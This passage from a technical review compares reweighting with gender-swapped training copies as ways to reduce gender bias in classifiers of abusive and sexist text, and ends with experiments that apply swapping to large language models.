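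The second bound lacks the factor $d_2$. Ignoring constants and inaccurate copies, reweighting needs about $d_2$ times as many texts for the same guarantee, which is 1.5 times as many in the small corpus and 5.6 times if only one tweet about men is sexist. But $D_z$ and $\lambda$ don't shrink as the dataset grows. With 200 tweets and $\delta=0.05$, the margins of error are 0.26 for reweighting and 0.12 for swapping, so swapping has the better guarantee if its inaccuracy terms total less than 0.14. With 20,000 tweets in the same proportions, they must total less than about 0.009. The bounds are upper limits for one fixed classifier, and the actual errors may rank differently.

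A simulation with eight groups followed this pattern. The researchers made inaccurate copies by moving each example only part of the way toward another group. With 600 training examples, even copies moved about a fifth of the way produced better classifiers than reweighting. In a separate test with a strong link between group and label, reweighting overtook those copies once the training set was large enough. Copies moved about 30% of the way did best in that test, reaching 84.9% accuracy with 1,999 examples, out of a possible 93.4%. These partly moved copies resemble a gender swap that changes the pronouns but leaves the names. They all have correct labels, so the simulation doesn't measure how much damage mislabelled copies do.

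Feder's team also ran tests on real text. They selected restaurant reviews so that mentions of food correlated with the rating, and had GPT-4 rewrite the reviews as if the reviewer had written more or less about food. On reviews without that correlation, a simple classifier was right 64% of the time after ordinary training, 68% after reweighting and 75% after training with the rewritten copies. GPT-4's general knowledge can't fully explain the gain, because unguided GPT-4 rewrites lowered accuracy to 62%. The copies had a smaller advantage in a test on finding personal details in medical notes from other hospitals, where F1 was 66.9 without treatment, 70.0 with reweighting and 71.9 with copies.

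### Whether new examples add anything to the weights

Adding copies changes the proportions of the group-label cells and also gives the classifier texts it has not seen. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, separate these effects by comparing generated examples with weights that produce the same proportions. They point out that the two methods are equivalent with unlimited data and a perfect generator.

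Their main simulation has 9,000 training cases in two groups, with 15 numbers describing each case. Dividing each group into positive and negative cases gives four cells, the smallest of which holds the 1,000 positive cases of group B. They made the cells equal in size by weighting the cases or by generating new ones with SMOTE or ADASYN. SMOTE places new points between neighbouring real ones, and ADASYN is a variant that adds more points where the classes are hard to tell apart. They also tried a search that chose how much to add to each cell. The gap is the difference between the groups in the share of positive cases caught. Both measures come from a test set with cells of equal size.

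| Training data | Gap, equal cells | Accuracy, equal cells | Gap, chosen by search | Accuracy, chosen by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | .236 | 73.5% | .167 | 73.1% |
| SMOTE | .214 | 75.6% | .145 | 75.3% |
| ADASYN | .206 | 75.8% | .153 | 75.2% |

Without treatment, the gap was .280 and accuracy was 61.9%. The new examples therefore help more than the weights alone, and with equal cells the confidence intervals don't overlap. But the weights alone account for about 60% of ADASYN's reduction in the gap and more than 80% of its gain in accuracy. Choosing better proportions mattered more than choosing between weights and new examples. Weights set by the search left a smaller gap than either generator did with equal cells.

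Ma and colleagues suggest that points placed between existing ones help by filling in sparse regions, even though they contain no outside information. Another possible reason is that some of the simulated features have extreme values. A large weight makes an outlier count more, whereas SMOTE places new points between the outlier and its neighbours.

SMOTE also did better than weighting on COMPAS criminal records, where the task was to predict reoffending and the groups were men and women. In another simulation, Ma's team varied the size of the smallest cell from 1,500 cases down to 30. Generated examples still mostly did better than weighting, but the results became unstable as the cell approached 30 cases. At that size, a generator has as little data to learn from as weighting does.

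Gender-swapping instead fills the cell with texts from another cell, so Ma's results may understate what swapping can add for general insults. The results provide little evidence about sexism, where the label carried over from the original text may be wrong, or about text in general, since all of Ma's data are numerical.

### Networks that fit every training text

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights influenced deep networks early in training, but that the effect faded over repeated passes through the data if the network could classify every training example correctly.

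The usual penalty explains why. Let $m$ be an example's margin, meaning how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary, measured in log-odds. For a large margin, the penalty is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 3.5 thus has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 3.5$, or 1.25. That shift matters when margins are around 2 but hardly matters when they reach 50. Margins can keep growing because a network that has every training text right can still lower the penalty by making all its scores more extreme. For a linear classifier, the boundary approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, whatever the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the effect formally. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024),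 theory also indicates that weights still matter when training ends after a limited number of steps.

One remedy is L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps the margins from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the effect of weighting, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on L2 regularisation because nobody can say how much of it produces the intended weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same contrast between L2 regularisation and dropout in image classifiers.

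The other remedy is to stop training early. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) notes that weighting does little for the balanced accuracy of large networks after full training, but can help when training stops sooner. In the experiments on abusive text, weighting changed the error rates of both Zhang's LSTM and Chen's BERT, so it still had an effect. Zhang and colleagues also weighted the validation data. If they chose among versions of the network from different stages of training, this would favour a version from before the effect faded.

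Swapping is less exposed to this problem because it adds examples to the training data. Suppose a linear classifier codes female words as +1 and male words as −1, and every text appears in both versions with the same label. If a boundary can separate the classes, the one that leaves the widest gap between them gives gender a weight of exactly zero. This is because reversing the sign of a nonzero weight would produce a different boundary with an equally wide gap, and only one boundary can have the widest gap. Deep networks have no such guarantee, but the matched pairs remain in their training data however long training lasts.

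### Redundant and harmful copies

Swapping also adds training time. Some implementations double the dataset by copying every text, even those without a gender word. For the Waseem and Hovy tweets, most of these copies are redundant. Zayed and colleagues counted only 1,617 gendered pronouns in 16,907 tweets, and a copy of "Oh my god.... When will this show end" is identical to the original.

Sobhani and Delany (2024), in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, copied only texts in which grammatical patterns such as "my mother" or "he thinks" indicated a person's gender. They trained BERT on three collections of hateful or offensive posts and measured the gaps between women and men on real held-out posts. The table gives the size of each gap in percentage points.

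| Dataset | Training | Training texts | False negative gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | unchanged | 13,000 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| | all copied | 26,000 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| | selective | 16,000 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Davidson | unchanged | 20,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| | all copied | 38,000 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| | selective | 24,000 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| SBIC | unchanged | 28,000 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| | all copied | 56,000 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
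| | selective | 36,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Selective swapping left the smaller gap in four of six comparisons and added only 20% to 29% to the training data. Average accuracy over the two classes never fell by more than half a point. This is good evidence that the unaltered copies are unnecessary. The evidence that leaving them out makes a classifier fairer is weaker, because each test split of the Waseem and Hovy data has only about 100 harmless tweets identified as being about men. The gap measured on one split therefore has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The results are averages over three splits.

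The pruning method of Zayed and colleagues also discards the altered copies whose swap changes the classifier's output least. On three datasets, it left smaller gaps than full swapping or the coin toss, while lowering AUC by no more than 3%. Of their selection rules, keeping the copies that changed the output least gave the worst fairness.

The comparison somewhat favours pruning. Zayed's team reported the best of up to 18 mixtures of originals and copies for each pruning rule, whereas full swapping had only one version. They also measured fairness on template sentences, and a classifier scores better on these if it is less sensitive to gender words.

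A large movement in the output can also have a legitimate cause. In one of the paper's examples, "I'm not sexist.. But women drivers are terrible", the output moves about as much as it does for a plain insult, "Kate you stupid woman!" The insult is just as abusive toward a man, but the remark repeats a stereotype about women, so its swapped copy probably doesn't deserve the label "sexist". The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so pruning by it may keep some of the most doubtful copies.

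Texts that people have edited to change the correct label also seem to help most when data are scarce. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) found that the advantage of such texts over ordinary examples levelled off as the dataset grew, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the edits. Gender-swapping with a fixed list of word pairs produces even less variety.

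### Large language models

A site that uses written instructions to tell a language model what to flag has no labelled training set to gender-swap or reweight. The two methods apply only if someone trains the model further or changes its pretraining text. Recent experiments on such models mostly test swapping, and they measure stereotypes rather than errors in detecting abuse.

*Rewriting History* reduced gender bias by swapping pronouns at that first stage. The researchers took partly trained versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, with one billion and seven billion parameters, and repeated a short stretch of training with the altered documents. Bias fell more in the smaller model. The team also repeated the stretch with the original documents, so it could attribute the difference to the pronouns. The stretch came early in training and lasted only 150 steps for the larger model, so the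 experiment can't show whether the change would last through the rest of training.

Further training of finished models has given less consistent results. To compare swapped and unswapped training text, Görge and colleagues had three models complete sentences such as "The nurse is a". The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, converted into the share of gendered words in the completions that were female.

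| Further training | Typically male jobs | Typically female jobs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21% | 71% |
| unswapped text | 20% | 60% |
| plain swaps | 64% | 85% |
| improved swaps | 53% | 74% |

The improved swaps brought typically male jobs close to balance, but unswapped text did not. For typically female jobs, unswapped text came closest to balance, and both kinds of swap made the model lean further toward women. Görge and colleagues attribute this to their program making copies only for the underrepresented gender, so that it added female versions of sentences about men but no male versions of sentences about women.

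On a published test of gender bias in language from Reddit, where zero is ideal, the same model scored −4.75 before additional training. Its score moved to −1.16 after training on unswapped text, but only to −1.41 and −1.55 after training on the two kinds of swaps. The additional training also lowered the model's accuracy at choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions from 60% to between 54% and 55%, with or without swaps.

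No one appears to have compared swapping and reweighting on a language model with billions of parameters trained to detect abuse. Such a model could easily fit a few thousand labelled tweets perfectly, and the effect of the example weights would then probably fade unless the engineer stopped training early or limited how far the parameters could move. Swapped copies would remain in the data, along with any wrong labels, which the model could also memorize.
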